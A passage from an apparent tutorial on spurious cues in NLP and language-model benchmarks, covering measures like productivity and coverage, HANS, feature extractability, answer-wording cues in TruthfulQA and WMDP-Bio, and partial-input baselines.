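| wasn't delicious | unfavourable | 40 |

A word can predict a label whether or not the label depends on it. For example, "pizza" occurs in 100 sentences, 80 of them favourable, and "wasn't" occurs in 50, 40 of them unfavourable. Both words have a productivity of 0.80, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the label, while replacing "wasn't" with "was" always does.

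If α is 0 and both βs are 0.5, each of the four endings occurs 50 times, and every word appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable sentences. No word predicts the label by itself, so this is a competency problem. But replacing "wasn't" with "was" still reverses every label. Neither criterion implies the other, because the label can be invariant to an informative word and can depend on an uninformative one.

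Other settings show how much balance each word requires. The last three columns give the share of sentences with the word that are favourable:

| α | β₊ | β₋ | "pizza" | "wasn't" | "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 69% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 69% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

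"Pizza" is uninformative if reviewers like both foods equally. "Wasn't" is uninformative only if happy and unhappy reviewers use negation equally often. "Delicious" is uninformative only if unhappy reviewers write "wasn't delicious" as often as happy ones write "was delicious", and people don't usually complain that way. A larger grammar would add more conditions. Eisenstein concludes that natural text will almost never meet them all, and that Gardner and colleagues attribute too much of the imbalance to biased writers.

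The grammar also shows what each criterion protects against. With the first row's settings, judging by the food alone would label 80% of the sentences correctly, and judging by the adjective alone would label 75% correctly. If tastes reversed and α became −0.6, the food rule's accuracy would fall to 20% while the adjective rule's stayed at 75%, which favours the causal criterion. But if both βs became 0.5, the adjective rule's accuracy would fall to 50%, no better than guessing, although the label depends on the adjective in every sentence. Only a reader who combines the verb with the adjective scores 100% at every setting, as one would expect from Gardner and colleagues' argument.

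Neither criterion separates "wasn't" from "delicious". Most people would say that "delicious" expresses an opinion and "wasn't" reverses one, and they might find it odder for a model to associate "wasn't" with bad reviews than "delicious" with good ones. Eisenstein notes that treating the two words differently requires further justification. He concludes that no definition of spuriousness is meaningful without domain knowledge. He recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though, on a plausible causal account, the label does not depend on them. For example, we can reasonably assume, without a full causal model of English, that changing an actor's name in a film review should not change its sentiment.

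### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replace the single question of whether a word matters with two probabilities. For a word x and a label y, they are:

- Probability of necessity: among items that contain x and have label y, the chance that the label would change if another word took x's place.
- Probability of sufficiency: among items that lack x and have a different label, the chance that putting x in would change the label to y.

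The replacement is a random word that fits the sentence. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both averages over many contexts. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They divide spurious features into irrelevant ones, which are neither necessary nor sufficient, and necessary ones, which a reader needs but cannot rely on alone.

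A director's name in a film review is usually irrelevant, but the title *Titanic* matters in a review that compares another film to it. "Not" is necessary in one of their inference examples, where the premise describes a differential that "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". Without "not", the contradiction disappears. The word is unnecessary if the premise describes a happy woman and the hypothesis has her saying angrily that something will not work.

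Joshi and colleagues discuss "not" directly, and their treatment of film titles carries over to "pizza". The other entries below come from applying the definitions:

| Word and label | Single-word criterion | Causal criterion | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza", favourable | spurious | spurious | low | low |
| "amazing", favourable | spurious | not spurious | high in a one-line review | high unless the context reverses it |
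| "not", contradiction | spurious | not spurious | high | low |
| "cat", contradiction | spurious | varies with the item | varies with the item | high if few premises mention cats |

The entry for "cat" shows that sufficiency, as an average over contexts, depends on the same choice of photographs that made the word suspicious. Putting a cat into a caption about dogs usually makes the caption false, so in a collection with few cat photographs, "cat" could look sufficient and therefore not very spurious.

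The formula for sufficiency also fits "not" less well than the informal description does. In the toy grammar, the only favourable sentences without "wasn't" contain "was delicious", and putting "wasn't" into them always makes them unfavourable. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 1 and the spuriousness 0, even though a fifth of the sentences with "wasn't" are favourable in the first example. The formula leaves out sentences that are already unfavourable, such as those with "was disappointing", which "wasn't" would make favourable. Joshi and colleagues seem to have a stricter idea in mind, that a sufficient word should produce its label in any context.

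### Which cues debiasing can remove

Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant cue with a necessary one in MultiNLI. For the irrelevant cue, they edited the data so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!", and 90% of those were neutral. The necessary cue was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The teacher paid the doctor" does not, and it shares fewer words with the premise.

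One way to debias a model is to balance its training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on balanced items with the cue and tested it on items without it, and vice versa. When the cue was "!!", accuracy was similar on both kinds of item. When the cue was word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap items did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. This is probably because low-overlap entailments require different knowledge, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing removes the benefit of relying on a cue, but it does not add the examples a model needs to learn other inferences.

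Another method erases the cue from the model's internal representation of the text by repeatedly removing whatever a linear classifier could use to detect it. Erasing "!!" made little difference to accuracy, but erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap items that were not entailments, the group most affected by this method.

Besides differing in whether they are necessary, "!!" is an artificial mark, while overlap is a relation between two sentences. A further experiment removed this second difference by using the same cue, the symbol 2, in two artificial tasks with sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed that label. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the cue became harder to detect inside models trained on the first task but remained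 easy to detect inside those trained on the second. A model that has to combine a cue with its context must represent the cue, so detecting the cue inside a model is not evidence of a shortcut.

The results for real text were less clear. Of three debiasing methods, only balancing by subsampling made "!!" much harder to detect, and a linear classifier still found it 97.7% of the time.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

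Researchers still disagree about whether "not" is a spurious cue in inference. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe negation as logically independent of the label, close to the opposite of what Joshi and colleagues say. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI and kept ten that predicted a label in two separate samples. GPT-4o then rewrote items to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and the researchers measured whether a classifier became less confident in the label associated with the pattern. They concluded that BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. They also tested BERT on 13 word patterns in two sets of film reviews and found that it exploited none. They had expected this, because a sentiment task measures sentiment words.

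Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of edit. Joshi and colleagues replace "not" with a random word, which often changes the label. Ravuru and Srivastava require a rewrite that keeps the label, so "will not grow" might become "will stay the same". By that standard, "amazing" is also dispensable, because "superb" can replace it. The edits therefore do not show that "not" is any less legitimate than "amazing". The result for film reviews also does not show that BERT ignores sentiment words, because a rewritten review that has to remain positive will usually contain other positive words, which could keep the prediction steady.

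*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines spuriousness for templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. A template is spuriously predictive of a subject area if it is significantly more common there than in the dataset as a whole. Like the single-word criterion, this definition requires no causal model. On its own, the definition would also count the template of "Where is Paris located?" as spurious in geography, where such questions are naturally common.

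The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, with a different template for each kind of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% with the usual template and 40% when the same facts appeared in a template from another subject area. Replacing key words with their opposites lowered the score only to 93%. Filling the usual template with random words lowered it to 13%, so the template alone was not enough to produce the answers. The researchers' case combines a correlation in the training data with a judgement that the template should not affect the answer, which is close to what Eisenstein recommends.

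### The best case for counting words

The single-word criterion is most convincing when applied to test sets. In the toy grammar, a reader who combines the verb and the adjective scores 100% whatever the values of α and the βs. Balancing the words doesn't change that score, but a reader who relies on one word drops to 50%. A test designer can therefore remove the reward for single-word rules without deciding which words are causally relevant, and anyone with the data can check the result by counting. Estimating necessity or sufficiency takes much more work, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, because people have to examine edited versions of the items.

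The objection about usual meanings applies mainly to training data. A model that never learned that "amazing" tends to be praise would lack something competent readers know, but a test does not have to reward a model for guessing from that knowledge. Gardner and colleagues are less certain that training data must be balanced. They write that competency problems require balanced data to evaluate systems and "(presumably) to train them", and suggest that researchers might collect training and test data in different ways.

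However, a balanced test is a poorer guide to how a model will perform on ordinary reviews, where "amazing" does predict a positive review. The criterion also depends on what counts as a simple feature, a choice that Gardner and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Gardner and colleagues also make an exception to their own rule. In another task, a model has to decide whether a phrase belongs with a verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or with a noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The combination of "have" and "of" predicts attachment to the noun almost perfectly, because a phrase with "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic English. They do not consider this correlation an artifact, but they needed their knowledge of English to decide that, because an artifact could produce the same counts.

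## Cues larger than a word

A cue does not have to be a word. Anything a program can compute from an item might predict its label, such as how many words two sentences share, which answer is longest, or which option differs most from the others. To measure such a cue, treat it as a rule r that looks at item i and either gives an answer, r(i), or gives none. If y(i) is the correct answer and n the number of items, the three measures are:

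- Applicability: α(r) = number of items for which r gives an answer
- Productivity: π(r) = (number of items with r(i) = y(i)) / α(r)
- Coverage: ξ(r) = α(r) / n

Choosing the warrant that contains "not" is one such rule. The accuracy gain from a rule is still its coverage times its utility. A rule that always gives an answer, such as "choose the longest option" when there are no ties, has a coverage of 1, so its productivity equals its accuracy.

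The definitions do not limit how complicated a rule can be. A rule that listed every item's correct answer would have a productivity and a coverage of 1. The figures are therefore informative only if the rule is simple or also works on items that were not used to find it.

### Three rules about shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined three rules for natural language inference. Each predicts entailment under a different condition:

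- Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

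McCoy and colleagues counted the items in MultiNLI's training split that support and contradict each rule. The split has 392,702 items and three labels, so the counts give these values:

| Rule | Supporting | Contradicting | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 0.89 | 0.62% | 0.34 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 0.95 | 0.34% | 0.21 |
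| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 0.95 | 0.27% | 0.17 |

The rows overlap, because every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence has full lexical overlap.

All three rules are reliable but rarely apply. A model that always followed the overlap rule would get only the 261 contradicting items wrong, or about 7 in every 10,000, so the problem would barely show in its training or test score. Even those 261 items are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to treat such pairs as contradictions and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

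To test whether models had adopted the rules, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). A program generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, 10,000 for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong one for the rest. A model only has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so chance accuracy is 50%.

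BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it labelled 95% to 99% of the pairs correctly when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy was 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Three models without BERT's pre-training scored 1% to 11% on these pairs.

BERT correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from an "if" clause or similar clause, but none of those that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The difficulty of the sentences cannot explain this pattern, because crowd workers, who averaged only 76% on HANS, did about equally well when the correct answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

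A rule that applies to 0.6% of the training data therefore largely determined BERT's answers to a class of sentences. A rule that covers few examples can add little to a benchmark score, but a model may still follow it consistently on other data.

The low coverage may also result partly from how strictly the researchers defined the rule. They counted only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. BERT may instead have learned that entailment becomes more likely as two sentences share more words, a pattern that would apply to far more of MultiNLI.

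McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training split. This raised the overlap rule's coverage from 0.6% to 7.7% and lowered its productivity from 0.89 to 0.53. After retraining on the enlarged split, BERT scored 100%, rounded, on every part of HANS, so it could make the distinctions.

In another run, however, the researchers left out examples whose passive premise entails the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors", but kept examples whose passive premise does not. BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong. It had probably learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

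### Why a model prefers one feature to another

BERT's failure is puzzling because other researchers had recovered who acts and who is acted on from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model's choice between two features depends both on how easily it can extract each one and on how often the training data contradict the unreliable one.

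They assume a target feature t, which always determines the label, and a spurious feature s, which usually occurs together with t. The evidence against s comes from training items that have s but not t. To measure how extractable a feature is, they train a classifier to detect it and calculate how many bits it would take to transmit the feature's values with the classifier's help. This number is called the minimum description length, or MDL. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. The relative extractability of the target is:

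relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A higher value means that the target is easier to extract compared with the spurious feature.

Their first experiment used sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was that a sequence contained a 2. They tried several target features, from "contains a 1" to "the first number equals the last". Half of the 200,000 training sequences had both features and a positive label, and the other half had neither feature and a negative label. The researchers then replaced a share p of the sequences with negative ones that contained a 2 but lacked the target. If the replaced sequences come equally from both halves, the spurious feature's productivity for the positive label is:

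π(s) = ((1 − p)/2) / ((1 − p)/2 + p) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

With p at 0.1%, the 2 has a productivity of 0.998, so a small neural network would gain almost nothing by ignoring it. But when the target was "contains a 1", which is about as easy to extract as the 2, the network learned to rely on the target alone and made no errors. When the target was "the first number equals the last", which has an MDL about a thousand times that of the 2, the network continued to rely on the 2 even when a large share of the training sequences contradicted it.

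The second experiment used 20 sets of computer-generated English sentences, which a model had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one set, the target feature was whether a negation licensed the word "ever", and the spurious feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the spurious one, because its "not" is in a different clause from "ever".

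For each set, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of contradicting examples that made a fine-tuned model almost perfect. Models needed fewer of these examples when the target was easier to extract. The rank correlation between relative extractability and this share was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained model. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to use it even if both features predicted the training labels perfectly.

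This may explain the results on HANS. Checking whether words recur is probably easier for BERT than working out who did what to whom, and only 0.07% of MultiNLI's training items contradict the overlap rule. That is less than the smallest non-zero share Lovering and colleagues tried.

Their experiments don't quite match MultiNLI, though. The spurious feature appeared in at least half of their training items, compared with 0.6% of MultiNLI's for full overlap, so they didn't test whether a model would also learn such a rare rule. They also didn't change how extractable a feature was in a pre-trained model and observe the effect, and they acknowledge that they hadn't shown the relationship to be causal.

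*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a similar preference in experiments where image models relied on a feature linearly related to the label over a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards. However, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that the idea of extractability is not straightforward to apply to models that learn from examples in a prompt.

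### Answering TruthfulQA by rule

Larger cues also occur in benchmarks that researchers use to assess the safety of language models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct answer and several incorrect ones. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that two rules were enough to answer most of the questions they examined without reading them:

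- Eliminate any answer that implies another answer, since only one can be correct. If "Puff the Magic Dragon" were about smoking weed, it would also be about smoking marijuana, so neither of those options can be right.
- Choose the option that differs most from the rest.

Turner and Kurzeja applied the rules by hand to 256 questions, where random guessing would score 22.4%. Always choosing the odd one out scored 73%. Using whichever rule left fewer options, and guessing among those, would score 79.6%, although Turner later noted that a logical error in the labelling may have made this figure slightly too high. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied the rules without seeing the questions, a gain of 44 points over random guessing. The procedure always gives an answer, so its coverage is 1.

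Whether a model can use these rules depends on how researchers run the test. In the original procedure, they scored each answer separately by the probability the model gave it, so the model could not compare the options. The weakness became important when other researchers began showing models all the options at once.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has only two options per question. Where possible, they chose incorrect answers that resembled the correct one in format and length. Almost every model they tested scored higher on this version, so they inferred that the extra options in the old version had not helped models much.

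That comparison is weaker than it looks, because random guessing scores 50% on the new version. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 61% on the old version and 75% on the new one. So it could have gained more than ten points from the odd-one-out rule on the old version and still scored higher on the new one.

Offering only two options prevents the odd-one-out trick but leaves other cues. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length, and how varied they are. Without access to the questions, the classifier correctly identified 68.9% of the answers in the revised version as true or false. Removing the two negation features lowered its accuracy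 to 58.2%.

Namjoo and colleagues also counted the true and false answers that contain each negation, which is enough to calculate an accuracy gain. Let T be the number of true answers with a word and F the number of false answers with it. A pair in which both answers contain the word adds one to each count, so it cancels out, and the gain from choosing the answer with the word is:

gain = (T − F) / (2n)

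The counts don't show how many pairs have the word in both answers, so they give only a range for productivity and coverage unless F is 0. For the 790 pairs in the revised version, the figures are:

| Word | True answers | False answers | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 | 0.80 to 1 | 18% to 31% | 9.2 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 | 1 | 7.7% | 3.9 |
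| not | 96 | 38 | 0.72 to 1 | 7% to 17% | 3.7 |

A negation at the start of an answer is a slightly better cue than any of these words. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, so choosing the answer that opens with one gains 9.5 points.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that negation is often appropriate in TruthfulQA answers, because the questions are about misconceptions. If someone asks what happens when you do a supposedly dangerous thing, the true answer is often "nothing". But a model that has learned to prefer cautious denials will do well on the benchmark whether or not it knows the facts.

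To test how misleading the cues could be, the researchers had a language model write 131 new questions whose false answers had the negations, hedges and greater length typical of true ones. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, each using representations from a different language model. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer to 26.7% of the new questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. After the researchers removed the 314 pairs that contributed most to the cues and retrained it, it scored 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly.

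Length alone can be an even stronger cue. In HaluEval, a model judges whether an answer is hallucinated, meaning false or unsupported. On the question-answering section, Turner and Kurzeja found that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated was right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. Namjoo and colleagues report that the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

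### The longest answer in WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions about biology related to bioweapons. The questions themselves are harmless, but researchers use them to estimate whether a model has dangerous knowledge, so a low score is a good result. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the longest answer scored 46%, 21 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Ignoring ties, this rule has a coverage of 1 and a productivity of 0.46.

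O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether filtering related documents out of a model's training data would keep it from learning this knowledge. If the model could score well by using cues, the filter would look less effective than it was. To check for cues, they gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the total. The researchers set these aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

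Luck cannot account for the 405 questions, because three models guessing independently would all be right on only about 20. But the models may have answered some of them using knowledge of biology, by recognising that only one option was a true statement. O'Brien and colleagues' method does not distinguish this from choosing the longest option, so some of the questions they removed may have been good tests of knowledge.

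The removal did change the results. These are the scores of the unfiltered model and of the one with the weaker of two filters:

| Training data | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by 42% on all questions and by 51% on the 868 kept. The filtered model still scored 57% on the removed questions, which suggests that cues or general knowledge of biology were enough to answer many of them.

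### Searching for rules automatically

People found most of these rules by reading items and noticing a pattern. A program can easily count every word or bigram, but it cannot list every possible rule. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) made the search manageable by having a program learn a grammar from the dataset.

The program first looks for a set of grammatical rules that makes the dataset's sentences as probable as possible, without using the labels. For pairs of sentences, the grammar produces both at once by matching words in the premise with words in the hypothesis or with nothing. "Man/woman" means the hypothesis has "woman" where the premise has "man". The program then breaks each sentence or pair into its grammatical parts and ranks the parts by how much information they give about the label. Finally, it groups similar parts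 that are associated with the same label.

For each group, Friedman and colleagues report how many training items contain it and what percentage of those have the most common label, which are its applicability and productivity. They used about 65,000 SNLI pairs with balanced labels, which is enough to estimate the coverage and accuracy gain of each pattern:

| Change from premise to hypothesis | Label | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy gain in points |
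|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite subject (man/woman, dog/cat) | Contradiction | 1,235 | 0.91 | 1.9% | 1.1 |
| Opposite verb (standing/sitting) | Contradiction | 695 | 0.93 | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| Same verb (walking/walking) | Entailment | 1,326 | 0.68 | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Added adjective (tall, sad) | Neutral | 1,945 | 0.72 | 3.0% | 1.2 |
| Added function word (to, for) | Neutral | 14,478 | 0.51 | 22% | 3.8 |

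The pattern with the lowest productivity has the largest gain, as often happens with common cues. These figures are somewhat too high because the program used the same labels to group the parts and to calculate the percentages.

The pattern "dog/cat" supports Gururangan and colleagues' explanation for the link between "cat" and contradiction. The search finds predictive patterns, but a person has to decide which are spurious.

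In film reviews, the program found that numerical ratings often predict the label. Of the 429 reviews with phrases such as "4/10", 96.8% were negative. The program also grouped these ratings with letter grades and star ratings, which a list of words would have treated as separate cues.

The method is slow on long sentences because the amount of computation grows with the cube of each sentence's length. Friedman and colleagues had to limit the length of the pairs, which excluded about a fifth of SNLI.

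Newer methods have different trade-offs. Namjoo and colleagues used their six features, which are quick to compute, to check 14 benchmarks, but their classifier can detect only the patterns that those features capture. A language model fine-tuned on the options alone can use any pattern it can learn. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) reached 83% on the revised TruthfulQA this way in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. But this method does not show which rules the model has learned, or how much of its score comes from knowing the facts.

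In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, a language model proposes patterns and the researchers check them on two samples. This comes closest to automating what a human reader does. The method could in principle find a rule such as "choose the odd one out", which depends on comparing the meanings of several options. Neither a grammar of sentence pairs nor a list of six wording features can express such a rule.

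## Showing that a model uses the cues

Finding a cue in a dataset does not show that a model follows it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an almost perfect cue in a benchmark for debugging AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Each item is a log of a failed run, and another model, the judge, has to name the step where the run went wrong. In 310 of the 311 logs in one set, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore has a coverage of 1 and a productivity of 0.997. GPT-4.1, prompted without examples, scored only 58.8%, so it cannot have followed this rule consistently. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but that score alone doesn't show whether they learned to find errors or to notice where the reasoning stops.

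### The partial-input test

Researchers usually look for evidence with the partial-input test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe it as training a new model from scratch on items with part of the input removed, then scoring it on test items cut down in the same way. If the new model beats the score for always giving the most frequent label, the part it saw contains information about the label that a model of this kind can learn. This doesn't show that the original model uses that information. Hiding part of the original model's input doesn't show it either, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. A model trained on pairs of sentences has never been given an item without a premise, so if its answer stays the same when the premise is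 hidden, that could mean it relies on the hypothesis, or only that it behaves unpredictably on unfamiliar input.

The test also doesn't identify the cues. Proebsting and Poliak measured how concentrated the cues were by giving a simple classifier only the most informative words in the hypotheses. With ten words, it scored above 60% on each of three datasets written by language models. On SNLI, ten words let it do barely better than always guessing the most frequent label, and it needed the full vocabulary to reach 64%.

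### Ten inference datasets

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* applies the test to ten datasets of three kinds. In some, people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. In others, people labelled pairs of sentences that researchers had put together by other means. A program built the rest from annotations made for other tasks. These are the accuracies on the development splits:

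| Dataset | Source of the pairs or labels | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote hypotheses | 69.2% | 33.8% | 35.4 |
| MultiNLI | people wrote hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% | 20.1 |
| SPR | program | 86.2% | 65.3% | 20.9 |
| SciTail | people labelled pairs | 66.6% | 50.4% | 16.2 |
| FN+ | program | 62.4% | 56.8% | 5.6 |
| JOCI | people labelled pairs | 61.6% | 57.7% | 3.9 |
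| ADD-1 | people labelled pairs | 75.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| SICK | people labelled pairs | 56.8% | 56.8% | 0 |
| DPR | program | 50.2% | 50.2% | 0 |
| MPE | people labelled pairs | 40.2% | 40.2% | 0 |

The hypothesis-only model's advantage over guessing the most frequent label has different causes in different datasets. SPR's hypotheses state properties of the participants in an event, such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". A model that knows experts are people and campaigns are not can label both without a premise. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on SPR's test split, while the best published result using both sentences was 80.6%. The researchers did not think it strictly wrong for a model to use this kind of knowledge, but they thought items that required the premise were more interesting.

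In FN+, the signal was bad grammar. A program had made the hypotheses by swapping a word for a possible paraphrase, which sometimes produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The researchers checked samples of 50 hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly. Of those labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled as not entailed. A high score on a partial-input test therefore doesn't show whether it came from knowledge of the world or from a flaw in the dataset.

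The results on DPR show that a low hypothesis-only score can also be misleading. One premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs". The hypothesis repeats everything in the premise except the pronoun, so a person could often judge it without the premise. The hypothesis-only model nevertheless did no better than always guessing the most frequent label, and neither did the best published model given both sentences. Both models were too weak to use the information in the hypothesis.

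### BERT without the whole argument

Niven and Kao used partial-input tests to argue that cues explained BERT's entire score on ARCT, the task of choosing the warrant that makes a reason support a claim. They trained BERT on four versions of the data, with 20 random starting points for each:

| What BERT saw | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
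| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

Their argument uses the last column and can be set out in six steps:

1. Without the claim, the reason or both, there is no complete argument for a warrant to fit, so any accuracy above 50% must come from cues.
2. With only the warrants, BERT reached 71.2%.
3. Adding the reasons raised this by 3.8 points, which must come from cues in the reasons or in their combination with the warrants.
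4. Adding the claims instead raised it by 2.0 points, for the same reason.
5. The sum of 71.2, 3.8 and 2.0 is 77.0, BERT's best score with everything.
6. Cues therefore account for all of BERT's performance.

The sum is exact, but it combines results from separately trained models. On the 444 test items, the best run with only the warrants got 316 right. Adding only the reasons gave 17 more, adding only the claims gave 9 more, and the best run with everything got 342. The sum accounts for the 342 only if the 17 and the 9 are different items and the full model got all of them right in addition to the original 316. Niven and Kao report only totals, and models with equal totals can get very different items right. In one of Xu and Gao's comparisons, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that saw only one step at a time each got 82 of 163 items right, but only 36 of these were the same items.

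The argument also depends on using the best run of each kind. The same sum with medians starts at 67.5%, loses 10.1 points for adding the reasons and another 17.2 for adding the claims, and ends at 40.2%, which is worse than guessing and 31 points below BERT's actual median with the full input. Adding reasons and claims probably doesn't do that much harm. Half of the runs with claims and warrants scored about 50% or less, which suggests that many of them failed to learn the task, as five of the 20 runs with the full input did. A median that includes so many failures is little help in measuring the effect of cues, but the best of 20 runs is partly luck. With 444 test items, a score of about 75% has a standard error of two points, so gains of 3.8 and 2.0 points are weak evidence that the reasons or claims contributed anything.

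The first step is also questionable. If the correct warrants tend to be more plausible statements about the world, a model could use knowledge to choose between them, as the hypothesis-only model did in SPR. Niven and Kao did not test for this.

The result for the warrants alone doesn't depend on the sum. With only the warrants, BERT kept 79% of its advantage over guessing in its best run and 83% in its median run. Two simpler networks did about as well with only the warrants as with the full input. Median accuracy went from 56.9% to 57.2% for one that ignored word order, and from 55.2% to 54.7% for one that read the words in sequence.

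These results show that a model could get most of BERT's score without the argument, but not that BERT ignored the argument when it had one. Niven and Kao's stronger conclusion, that BERT "learned nothing about argument comprehension", depends on separate evidence from mirrored items, which keep the warrants but negate the claim so that the other warrant is correct. BERT's best run scored 53% on a test set with both original and mirrored items.

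### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

Researchers have also used partial-input tests to certify that datasets offer no easy way to cheat, but a model that fails with part of the input may still be able to cheat with all of it. Feng and colleagues showed this by building two altered versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of the label. Each hypothesis occurs once with every label, so a model that sees only the hypothesis cannot do better than chance, but one that also sees the premise can read the answer there.

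A test with only the premise would expose that trick, so the other version hides the label in both sentences. Each premise begins with one of three code words, and so does each hypothesis. Together the two code words determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | With B in the hypothesis | With D in the hypothesis | With F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
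| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so its productivity is 1/3, no better than chance. Each pair of code words has a productivity of 1. The code words alone therefore let a model score 100% when it is given both sentences, but they don't help when it is given only one.

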